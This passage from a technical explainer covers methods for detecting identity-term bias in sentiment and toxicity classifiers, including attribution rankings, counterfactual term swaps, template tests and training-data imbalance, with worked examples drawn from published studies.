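Liu and Avci applied the first three steps, using only signed means, to a toxicity classifier and about 32,000 test comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The mean attribution was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual", 0.071 for "queer" and 0.012 for "lesbian". On average, "gay" accounted for 27 percentage points of the estimated probability of toxicity in comments that contained it. The average over the whole vocabulary was −0.002, but this is a weak comparison. Some people use "gay" as an insult, so part of its 0.272 may reflect real toxicity, and the later steps are needed to find out how much.

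The signed mean can also hide an effect. Suppose "Muslim" occurs in 200 texts that a sentiment classifier has scored. In 120 of them, mostly restaurant reviews, its attribution is +0.10. In the other 80, mostly about air travel, it is −0.15. The signed mean is (120 × 0.10 − 80 × 0.15)/200 = 0, so a ranking by signed mean would place "Muslim" among the words that don't matter. The mean absolute value, which ignores the signs, is (120 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.15)/200 = 0.12.

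The mean absolute value for "Muslim" needs a baseline for comparison, because even random noise has a mean absolute value above zero. Suppose the control word "local" occurs in 210 reviews and travel texts, with a signed mean of zero and a mean absolute value of 0.03. "Muslim" then moves scores four times as much as an ordinary adjective in the same kinds of text. The absolute value doesn't show the direction of the effect, so the next step is to split the texts by topic, which reveals the penalty in the travel texts.

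Rare words cause a different problem, because their mean attributions are noisy. Suppose a word's attributions typically vary by 0.15 from text to text. The mean will then be off by about 0.15/√400, or 0.0075, for an identity term that occurs in 400 texts, but by about 0.15/√2, or 0.106, for a word that occurs in two. If the collection contains 5,000 of these two-text words, none with any real effect, about 860 of them will have a mean below −0.10 by chance. An identity term with a true mean of −0.10 will rank below 860th place, and in a fresh sample of texts a different set of rare words will rank ahead of it.

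Requiring each word to occur in at least 50 texts removes nearly all of these chance results, but it also removes the names of small groups from the ranking. Including those names requires finding or writing more texts that contain them.

Control words also matter because explanation methods favour certain words and positions even when these are unrelated to the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two versions of BERT on artificial texts with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. In one set, each text was a random sequence of 20 periods and commas. For every test text, they recorded which symbol received the strongest attribution. Without bias, the strongest attributions would be spread evenly over the 20 positions and the two symbols, and they measured the deviation from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

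For the newer model, plain gradients deviated by 0.66 on position, strongly favouring the start of the text, and by only 0.01 on the choice of symbol. Integrated gradients deviated less on position (0.16) but more on the symbol (0.10), favouring periods over commas. These deviations would probably be smaller for a classifier that has learned a real task. But identity terms often come early in a text, as in "As a deaf guest, I ...", and an explanation method that favours the first few words will make them look important. A good control word should therefore also occur in similar positions.

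The last step, reading the texts, can show that an interpretation based on the ranking is wrong. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of its most important words was "Posting". The reason isn't clear from the ranking, but reading the messages shows that the word is part of the header. It occurs in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism group. An identity term may likewise rank high because it appears in a forum's name or a signature line, or because one prolific author uses it often.

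### A ranking from a hate-speech classifier

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) made such a ranking for a hate-speech classifier, then used other texts to check whether the ranking pointed to real errors. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the posts as hateful.

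For the explanations they used Sampling and Occlusion, a method that separates a word's own effect from the effect of its combination with its neighbours. The importance of a word or phrase p is

φ(p) = E[ s(x) − s(x∖p) ]

where s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", and x∖p is the text with p replaced by padding symbols. E stands for an average over 20 versions of the text, in which a language model has filled in new words around p. Plain occlusion gave "gay" −0.20 in "My gay colleague complained", mostly because of "complained". Sampling and Occlusion would also try sentences in which the colleague laughed or telephoned, and the average would move toward −0.05, the effect of "gay" alone.

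Kennedy and colleagues averaged these values for each word over 1,586 test posts. Of the 20 words with the highest mean importance, nine are slurs or other offensive names for groups, as one would hope. Another seven are ordinary words that ranked far above "bastard", which was in 819th place: "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "muhammad", "mexican" and "muslim". The remaining four are "nihon" (a Japanese name for Japan), "nuke", "niro" and "nitrous". Kennedy and colleagues don't explain these, but "nitrous" can hardly appear many times in 1,586 posts, so a likely reason is that the values for rare words are unstable.

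The ranking alone doesn't prove that the classifier makes mistakes, because hateful posts on Gab often do mention Jews and Muslims. Kennedy and colleagues therefore looked for harmless texts with the same words. They trained a linear model on the Gab posts and picked 25 identity terms from its most heavily weighted words, including "muslim", "black", "women" and "homosexual". Then they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained these terms. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, apart from quotations, so every "hate" label would be a false positive. BERT gave this label to 22% of the articles.

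Newspaper articles differ from Gab posts in many ways, so the identity terms may not have caused all of these errors. To test this, Kennedy and colleagues deleted the 25 terms from the training and test texts. The share of articles labelled as hate fell to 10%, which suggests that the terms had caused about half of the errors. But the classifier also found fewer of the hateful posts on Gab, 60% instead of 67%, since a post may be hateful only because of whom it is about.

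Their alternative was to keep the words and penalise their importance during training. The learning algorithm minimised

L = L′ + α Σ [φ(w)]²

where L′ is the ordinary training error, the sum runs over the identity terms in a text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ averages over many contexts, the penalty acts mainly on what "muslim" contributes by itself. The classifier can still learn that the word is part of an attack when certain other words surround it.

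Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later repeated most of these experiments in *Reproducibility Report*. The table gives both sets of results, in percent, for classifiers trained on Gab. F1 measures how well the classifier detects hate speech on Gab, and the newspaper columns give the share of articles it correctly labelled as harmless.

| Training | F1, Kennedy and colleagues | Newspaper, Kennedy and colleagues | F1, Purohit and colleagues | Newspaper, Purohit and colleagues |
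|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | not repeated | not repeated |

Both columns for each team matter, because a classifier that never predicts hate would get every newspaper article right. In the original experiments, the strong penalty reduced false positives as much as deletion did and lowered F1 much less. The weak penalty seems to improve F1 slightly, but the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training. Purohit and colleagues got lower numbers almost throughout, but they confirmed that the weak penalty raises newspaper accuracy without lowering F1, though the gain was small.

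The results differ on a second collection, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Kennedy and colleagues found that the strong penalty raised newspaper accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%. Purohit and colleagues measured 91.9% without it and 90.9% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs, though they lacked the time to run the penalised version as often as they wanted. Ordinary training had left few errors to correct on this collection, so the benefit of the penalty seems to depend on how biased the classifier was initially.

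After the penalty, "Muslim" fell from 20th to 1,875th place in the ranking, and "bastard" rose to fifth. "Traitor", "infection" and "poisoned" also entered the top 20, which Kennedy and colleagues read as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context of the identity terms. However, "stayed" rose from 5,625th place to 19th, and "nitrous", which had not been penalised, fell 597 places, so some of the movement is probably noise.

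Liu and Avci had tried a similar penalty a year earlier, using integrated gradients. Without the penalty, their toxicity classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144, and overall accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. They acknowledge that the penalty also makes the classifier give less weight to an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. They also tried giving more weight in training to comments with identity terms. This also raised accuracy slightly, to 95.7%, but the mean attribution of "homosexual" rose from 0.085 to 0.388.

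Once a penalty has pushed attributions toward zero, low attributions are no longer independent evidence that the bias is gone. The newspaper articles were a useful check because training had not optimised for them.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

A hate-speech classifier should use the word "women" when it judges "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but it shouldn't label every text containing "women" as hateful. A single attribution doesn't distinguish these two kinds of reliance, so Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues replaced it with two numbers.

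A word is *necessary* for a prediction if changing the word tends to change the prediction. It is *sufficient* if putting the word into other texts tends to produce the prediction. For a word i, a prediction y, and texts c that resemble the original, the definitions are

necessity = P( f(c with word i replaced) ≠ y, given that c contains word i and f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with word i inserted) = y, given that c lacks word i and f(c) ≠ y )

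For a perfect hate-speech classifier, "women" in "I hate women" would have high necessity and low sufficiency.

Balkır and colleagues estimate a word's necessity by blanking it out together with random other words, having a language model fill the gaps, and counting how often the "hate" label disappears. They estimate its sufficiency by keeping the word, replacing random parts of the rest, and counting how often the label remains. They use about 100 altered texts per word, and texts with fewer changes count for more in the necessity score. Filling the gaps produces more natural sentences than deleting words. The language model must be trained only on harmless comments, because otherwise it might complete a sentence about women with an insult, and the "hate" label would then be correct.

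They trained six BERT classifiers on three collections, once with labels for hate speech and once with labels for abuse in general. They then measured both scores for "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful sentences, and compared them with the classifiers' errors on harmless ones. Two of the classifiers for general abuse, trained on Twitter collections by Founta and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, show why the distinction is useful:

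| Result | Founta collection | Davidson collection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SHAP value of "Muslims" | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Necessity of "Muslims" | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Sufficiency of "Muslims" | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims labelled abusive | 78% | 22% |
| Abuse of objects labelled abusive | 37% | 14% |

The first classifier labels most harmless sentences about Muslims as abusive, and the second does so far less often. The sufficiency scores reflect this difference, but the SHAP values for "Muslims" are the same in both classifiers. Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, ranking by sufficiency gives nearly the same order as ranking by error rate.

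Low necessity is meant to predict another kind of false positive, in which a classifier flags hostile language whatever its target, as in "I really can't stand cauliflower". The evidence for this is weaker. The Founta classifier in the table has the lowest necessity scores for both groups and makes the most such errors. But a hate-speech classifier trained on the Davidson collection had a necessity of only 0.58 for "women" and labelled just 2% of the sentences about objects as hateful.

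In a sentiment classifier, an identity term should be neither necessary nor sufficient for a negative label, since "I hate women" and "I hate oranges" are both negative. High necessity, which is desirable in a hate-speech classifier, would therefore suggest bias here.

### Does praise count equally for every group?

All the methods so far give scores to words. Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted to know whether a toxicity classifier uses sentiment the same way when a sentence names a particular group. No single word stands for sentiment, so they used concept-based explanations, which measure a classifier's response to an idea defined by examples.

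Their method, called Testing Concept Activation Vectors, works in three steps. First, one writes short sentences that express the concept, such as "They are terrible" and "They are awful" for very negative sentiment. The network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the average of 50 such lists is the concept vector v. Second, one takes an unrelated text x and calculates whether a tiny step from its representation in the direction of v would raise the score for a label:

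S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here h is the score for the label and ∇h(x) is its gradient at the representation of x. Third, one repeats this for 1,000 random tweets and calculates the share for which S(x) is positive. Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated this share for 100 versions of v, each from a different random choice of sentences, and compared the average with the average for a meaningless concept made from random tweets.

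With "They are ___", the classifier behaved sensibly. The result for the label "toxic" was 0.87 for very negative adjectives and 0 for neutral, positive and very positive ones. Then they put groups in place of "they":

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative adjective | Neutral adjective | Very positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 |
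| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Even sentences like "Gay people are wonderful" move the classifier toward "toxic" in 93% of the random tweets. The classifier had this pattern even though its developers had trained it with a method meant to equalise its error rates across groups.

The figures measure how often the score would rise, not by how much, so a result of 0.93 could in principle consist of tiny increases. Such a result also doesn't show that the classifier misreads praise of gay people. The concept vector contains the group's name as well as the adjective. The simplest explanation, which Nejadgholi and colleagues also give, is that the name alone raises the toxicity score so much that no adjective can offset it. An aggregated attribution for "gay" could have revealed much the same thing.

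The classifier responded too little to negative adjectives when the subject was "disabled people". These adjectives hardly moved its prediction toward "toxic", although they had a strong effect when the subject was "these people". With neutral adjectives, neither subject had any effect, so a test that used only neutral sentences would have missed this problem.

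## What does swapping identity terms reveal?

Explanation methods give different results partly because they represent a missing word differently. Swapping one identity term for another avoids that choice because no word is missing. Changing only the identity term and recording the difference in scores, called the counterfactual gap, is a controlled experiment. A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so if the scores differ, the changed word caused the difference.

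An attribution doesn't show how the classifier would treat another group. In the earlier example, "My gay colleague complained" scored 0.30, and occlusion gave "gay" an attribution of −0.20. That attribution is the same whatever "My straight colleague complained" scores. If that sentence also scores 0.30, the counterfactual gap is zero, and the classifier marks down both mentions of sexual orientation equally. If it scores 0.48, the gap is −0.18, and the classifier marks down "gay" much more than "straight".

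A swap shows that a word caused a difference, but not which property of the word was responsible. The replacement may be rarer than the original, sound odd in the sentence or have a second meaning. A swap also tests words, not people, a point Garg and colleagues make in defence of their method. Anyone can change a word in a text, although it may make no sense to change a person's race and leave everything else about the person the same.

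### Measuring the gaps

Garg and colleagues call their criterion counterfactual token fairness. Let f(x) be the score of a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts that result from exchanging an identity term in x for another one from a fixed list. A classifier meets the criterion with tolerance ε if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

They measure how far a classifier is from this with the CTF gap, which averages the absolute gaps over all the x′ in Φ(x), and then over all texts that have counterfactuals.

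Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, added four more measures. They insert each name n from a list into each text x and write xₙ for the result:

- ScoreSens(n) = average over x of [ f(xₙ) − f(x) ]
- ScoreDev = average over x of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names
- ScoreRange = average over x of [ highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ) ]
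- LabelDist = average over n of [ 1 − |A ∩ Aₙ| / |A ∪ Aₙ| ]

In the last formula, A is the set of texts that have a given label, such as "positive", in their original form, and Aₙ is the set that have that label with the name n swapped in.

The same measures work for identity terms. Here are invented scores for four sentences:

| Text | No term | "Canadian" | "Mexican" | "Turkish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
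| The ___ waiter was friendly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| The ___ waiter brought the menu | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The ___ waiter forgot our order | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| I asked the ___ waiter for the bill | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| **ScoreSens** | | +0.018 | −0.063 | 0.000 |

ScoreSens is the average difference from the "No term" column. For "Mexican" it is (−0.04 − 0.09 − 0.06 − 0.06)/4, or about −0.063. "Turkish" changes every score, but its ScoreSens is zero because it raises the third sentence's score by 0.06 and lowers the other three by a total of 0.06.

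The scores for the three nationalities have ranges of 0.06, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08 in the four sentences, which average to a ScoreRange of 0.095. ScoreDev is 0.039. The CTF gap is 0.063, with each of the twelve sentences that name a nationality used as x in turn.

For LabelDist, let a score above 0.5 mean "positive". Three of the sentences are positive without a term. With "Mexican" only the friendly waiter's is, so the distance for that term is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The other two nationalities change no label, and LabelDist is 0.67/3, or 0.22. (The distance is not the share of texts that change their label. "Mexican" changes two labels out of four.)

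Only ScoreSens shows whether a term raises or lowers the score. ScoreDev, ScoreRange and the CTF gap would be just as large if a different nationality scored lowest in each sentence, and the classifier would then be erratic but not biased against anyone. LabelDist depends heavily on how many texts score near the threshold. In the template sentences of Venkit and colleagues, clinical disability terms lowered the score from Google's service by only 0.04 on average, but LabelDist was 0.20. Everyday disability terms lowered TextBlob's score by 0.21, with a LabelDist of 0.72.

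A classifier can have a gap of zero and still score both sentences wrongly. An ordinary toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. Garg and colleagues then trained a version with every identity term on their list replaced by the same placeholder, so it could not tell the terms apart. This closed the gap, but both sentences now scored 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier mislabelled two harmless sentences instead of one.

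### Famous names in ordinary comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their measures to 4,000 real comments from Facebook, Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her", which they replaced with the names of controversial celebrities. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest sentiment scores across names averaged 0.36 to 0.42, depending on where the comments came from. For toxicity, the average gap was just over 0.10.

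They conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because sentiment scores run from −1 to 1 and toxicity scores from 0 to 1. As a share of the scale, the ranges are about 18–21% for sentiment and 10–12% for toxicity, so the sentiment model is less than twice as sensitive. ScoreRange also exaggerates the effect of a typical name, because it compares the two most extreme names for each comment and grows with the length of the list. The standard deviation of the sentiment scores was only 0.07 to 0.08.

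Some of the differences are still hard to defend. The sentiment model scored "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.60, although both express the same feeling. The toxicity model rated the Katy Perry sentence more toxic, at 0.80 against 0.69, so the models had learned different associations with the same names. These names refer to individuals, not groups, but the same procedure applies to first names common in one group.

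### Templates

Hand-written templates give the tester the most control over the sentences. The Equity Evaluation Corpus consists of them, and they are central to CheckList, a testing method and software tool from Ribeiro and colleagues. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "I am a black woman", which should be neutral. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a person's name. A directional test makes a change with a known expected effect, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not raise its sentiment score.

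In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services and two research models. In the invariance tests, a model failed if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The table gives the failure rates in percent:

| What changed in the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
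| A place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| A neutral word, such as "that" | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| The order of two adjacent letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The name test replaced "Sharon" with "Erin" and "Jon" with "Sean", so it measures a model's instability rather than whether it favours a group. Its failure rate is therefore a useful baseline for bias tests. If Google's service failed 15% of swaps between African American and European American names, it would be doing no worse than on swaps of names in general, or of words like "that". Many bias tests report failure rates without such a comparison.

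All three commercial services always rated sentences of the form "I am a black woman" as neutral. Two years earlier, Google's service had given some similar sentences negative scores, so the company had apparently corrected at least the simplest cases. Ribeiro and colleagues add that the services are merely "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

BERT labeled these neutral sentences negative when they contained "gay" and positive when they contained "straight". That difference between groups is evidence of bias, but the failure to answer "neutral" is not, because BERT was trained on only two labels, positive and negative. It also failed 94.6% of the tests on neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian".

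### Edits of real texts

Real reviews are longer and messier than templates, and they often refer to a person several times. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) turns film reviews and tweets into templates. It finds a person's name and every word that refers to the same person, so that "Jake", "his" and "he" can become "Julia", "her" and "she" together. It keeps a text only if it mentions a single person and the software recognises every reference to them. It then inserts 30 common American men's names and 30 women's names, and records every pair of male and female versions that the classifier labels differently.

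On five classifiers trained on film reviews, BiasFinder produced 42,349 such pairs and the Equity Evaluation Corpus produced 22,942. On five trained on tweets, the counts were 124,417 and 2,110. Asyrofi and colleagues present these counts as evidence that BiasFinder is better at exposing bias, but it also generates many more texts. Per generated text, the corpus produced about ten times as many pairs on the film-review classifiers, and BiasFinder produced about eight times as many on the tweet classifiers. Swapping one name probably seldom changes the label of a long review but easily changes that of a short tweet.

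Asyrofi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pairs may come from ordinary errors. Counting how often the label changes when one man's name is swapped for another's would show how many do.

Two native speakers rated how natural the edited texts were, on a scale from 1 to 3. Swaps of names from different countries averaged 3.0 and gender swaps 2.61, but occupation swaps averaged only 1.77. In one review, the "driver of the tour car" became the "secretary of the tour car". Occupation swaps also produced by far the most label changes on film reviews, 723,416. Much of that number comes from trying 79 occupations in each text, and some labels may have changed because the text no longer made sense.

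Swapping words from a list can't handle indirect references to a group. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a large language model to rewrite comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes. Software filtered out poor rewrites, and human raters judged the rest. A rewrite counted as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label as the original and had a similar enough meaning.

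The rewritten comment reads well, but the experiment is less controlled because the two versions differ in religion, clothing and the sex of the people, any of which could have caused a gap in scores. The same trade-off arises in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022), which changes several identity terms in a text at once because earlier methods focused on short texts or texts with only one such term.

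### Sentences written by language models

In the 2025 test of 14 popular sentiment models, Kardkovács and colleagues had a chatbot write the test sentences. The tester supplies only a type of bias and the groups, for example "gender" with "he" and "she". The chatbot then lists stereotypes about each group, such as "leader" or "homemaker", writes sentences based on them, and rewrites each sentence for the other groups. Between 78% and 93% of its first sentences were positive, so the method uses another prompt to get versions with the opposite sentiment.

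Rewording the sentences exposed more failures. On average, a model failed 118 of the original test cases. Changing the vocabulary revealed bias in another 51 cases where the original wording had not, and changing the grammar did so in eight. For example, a sentence about a programmer who "immersed himself" or "herself" in coding caused no failure, but a version that began "Immersed in coding, he" or "she" did. Some of these extra failures may be due to chance, since each new wording gives an unstable model another opportunity to fail.

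Kardkovács and colleagues compare sets of test sentences by the share of cases that models fail, and treat a higher share as a sign of a better test. For race, the 14 models failed an average of 7.2% of cases from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 11.2% from the chatbot's sentences and 12.9% from CrowS-Pairs, which crowd workers wrote. But bad pairs also raise the failure rate. CrowS-Pairs includes a stereotype about the eyes of Asian people that becomes nonsense when the sentence is about White people. A model may score the two versions differently because one of them makes no sense.

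The chatbot made many mistakes of this kind. When asked to make a religious school Muslim, it changed a "Sunday school teacher" to a "Friday school teacher". When asked to make a group of Latino friends White, it had them go to "the American club". An automatic filter discarded 17.6% of the test cases, mostly because a sentence lacked a relevant term or the chatbot returned it unchanged. Two of the researchers removed another 635 by hand.

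Odd sentences still remained. The examples that more than one model failed include "the teenager man" and "the wheelchair user woman". In one pair, the first sentence gives an elderly man "a new lease on life" during a tour of Europe, and the second gives it to the "teenager man". If the second sentence scores lower, the cause could as easily be its grammar, or the oddness of a teenager getting a new lease on life, as a bias about age.

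### Words with several meanings

The chatbot also had trouble with the word "straight". Asked for sentences about straight people, it wrote one about a strict teacher and another about a boy who "went straight to the court" to play basketball. Swapping terms in real texts can cause the same problem. Replacing "straight" with "gay" in the basketball sentence produces nonsense, as does replacing "black" with "Asian" in a sentence about black coffee.

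*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) presents a lexicon that records such double meanings and whether people use a term to demean a group. It contains about 15,000 English terms and word forms for race and nationality, religion, and gender and sexual orientation, compared with 50 terms in the list that Dixon and colleagues used for toxicity classifiers. Its accompanying software decides whether "black" refers to race in a sentence by checking whether the word describes a person.

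Matching words against the lexicon alone achieved an F1 score of 91.1% on a large collection of online comments in which people had marked the references to groups. Adding the check for double meanings made the overall result worse, because it also discarded genuine references to people. The check may still be worth using in a word-swap test, because a missed reference only leaves one text out of the test, while a false match adds a nonsensical pair to the results.

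### When the two texts deserve different scores

Swapping an identity term can change what a text means, even when the result is grammatical and the swap replaces the right sense of the word. A good classifier should then score the two versions differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is often an insult, unlike "That's so straight". Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". The problem also occurs in sentences without insults. Changing "women" to "men" in "Women can vote at last" turns good news into a statement that is mostly puzzling.

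If developers train a classifier to score all such pairs equally, it loses information it needs. Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty on counterfactual gaps. It missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals and that none of the 20 did.

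They propose requiring equal scores only for comments that people have labelled non-toxic. A comment that is harmless about one group is usually harmless about others, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it attacks. This works fairly well for measuring gaps, with exceptions such as "black power" and "white power". It didn't work for training. When they penalized gaps only on non-toxic comments, the average gap on toxic ones still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to represent all the identity terms in nearly the same way.

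Sentiment analysis has no equally convenient rule. Garg and colleagues expect asymmetric pairs there too, but they don't expect them to be concentrated under one label. The sentence about women voting, for example, has positive sentiment.

Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that individual pairs may be asymmetric, but argue that trends across a varied collection of texts still indicate bias. This argument is convincing when asymmetric pairs are rare or favour different groups in different texts, but less so for a word like "gay" in online comments, where its use as an insult repeatedly lowers the correct score.

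For terms like these, a tester gets better evidence from sentences whose sentiment clearly doesn't depend on the group, such as "I asked the ___ waiter for the bill", though these are less varied than real comments. The tester can also have people judge whether both versions of a sentence deserve the same label, as Fryer and colleagues did, and drop the pairs that don't.

### When only one version sounds normal

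Some pairs differ only in the group they name, but people would write only one of them. English-language writers often mention that a president or a chief executive is Black and seldom mention that one is White. Linguists call this markedness, where writers add a word for what departs from the assumed norm and leave the norm unstated. A template that requires a race in every sentence therefore produces phrases like "White president", which are rare in the texts that language models learn from.

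In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found that swapping identity terms in templates may distort measurements of bias. They trained language models of several sizes and families to label sentiment, inserted terms for six racial groups into three sets of templates, and counted how often each model wrongly labelled a neutral or positive sentence as negative. On the most varied set, most models made this mistake significantly more often for "White" than for the average group. Terms for African Americans had a similar but smaller effect in several models. The pattern also appeared when the researchers asked four of the models for a label without this training.

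Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the explicit word "White" leads to errors because it makes a sentence unusual, but they didn't test this directly. They don't believe that the models are biased against White people. Another possibility is that writers who mention that someone is White are often writing about racism or racial conflict, so the models may have learned a real association between the word and unpleasant topics. In either case, the gap reflects a real effect of the word, but it is weak evidence of how the models treat texts about White people, because most of those texts don't contain the word.

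The effect also makes "White" a poor standard of comparison for other groups. Suppose a sentence scores 0.60 without a term, 0.52 with "White" and 0.50 with "Black". The gap between the two terms is only −0.02. But writers who mean a White person usually leave the race out, so the gap in practice is −0.10, from 0.60 to 0.50. The developers of the language model GPT-3, whom Kohankhaki and colleagues cite, likewise suggested that text with no stated race better represents how a model treats White people.

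A sentence with no identity term is an imperfect control, because adding almost any adjective may change the score a little. To account for this, testers can also try adjectives unrelated to identity groups, as Venkit and colleagues did in their disability tests.

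## Does the bias come from the training data?

Finding that a classifier marks down the word "gay" doesn't show where the bias came from. The word may occur mostly in negative texts among the labelled examples. The classifier may have inherited associations from a pretrained language model or word embeddings, which learned them from text that nobody labelled for sentiment. It may rely on a sentiment lexicon, a list of words marked as positive or negative, that reflects its makers' views. Or the annotators may have labelled harmless texts as negative because of the group mentioned in them.

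These sources of bias need different remedies. Adding texts can correct an imbalance in the labelled examples, but not if annotators mislabel the new texts too.

### An imbalance in the labelled examples

The best-documented case of bias from labelled examples is a toxicity classifier. Dixon and colleagues trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and found that "gay" occurs in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic:

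P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

Over half of the comments with the word are toxic, six times the average rate. (Dixon and colleagues seem to round their percentages to one digit, so the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 75%.) The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual".

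Only about 640 training comments contain "gay", and about 270 of those are harmless. Dixon and colleagues argue that so few examples give a network little training in telling hostile uses of the word from harmless ones, so it treats the word itself as toxic.

They then tried to remove the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data as non-toxic examples. The passages contained the most affected terms, and there were enough of them to bring each term's share of toxic texts in line with the overall average. They balanced texts of different lengths separately, because short comments are more often toxic. Annotators checked only 1,000 of the passages and judged 99.5% of those non-toxic.

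As a control, they trained the same network with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". Half of the sentences were toxic.

| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
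| Differences in false positive rate between terms | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negative rate between terms | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Quality of ranking on the template sentences (1 is perfect) | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The first two rows add up how far each term's error rate is from the overall rate. The totals are high because they apparently cover all ten runs. The differences in false positive rate fell by 29% with the chosen passages but rose by 5% with the random ones.

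Adding the passages with harmless uses of the identity terms also gave the network more data, more encyclopedic prose and a smaller share of toxic texts, any of which could have made it less likely to call a sentence toxic. The random passages used as a control brought the same three changes and didn't help, so the harmless uses probably account for the improvement. Dixon and colleagues don't report matching the random passages for length, so the two sets may also differ in length.

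The experiment shows that the imbalance caused part of the bias. Most of the variation between terms remained afterwards, and the experiment can't show whether it came from an imbalance that the passages didn't correct or from something else.

### A biased classifier whose labels never mention the groups

A classifier can also be biased against words that none of its labelled examples contain. In ConceptNet's 2017 programming tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, Robyn Speer built such a classifier from widely used parts. Its labelled examples are single words from a published sentiment lexicon, such as "easygoing" and "unpopular". The classifier learns to predict from a word's embedding whether the word is positive or negative, so it can score any word that has an embedding, including "Mexican" and "Emily".

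A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative", so zero is neutral. A sentence's score is the average over its words. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04. Replacing "Italian" with "Chinese" gave 1.41, and replacing it with "Mexican" gave 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

Because the score is an average, one can assign the gap between two such sentences exactly, without an explanation method. The program splits "Let's" into "let" and "s", so each food sentence has six words:

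score = [s(let) + s(s) + s(go) + s(get) + s(___) + s(food)] / 6

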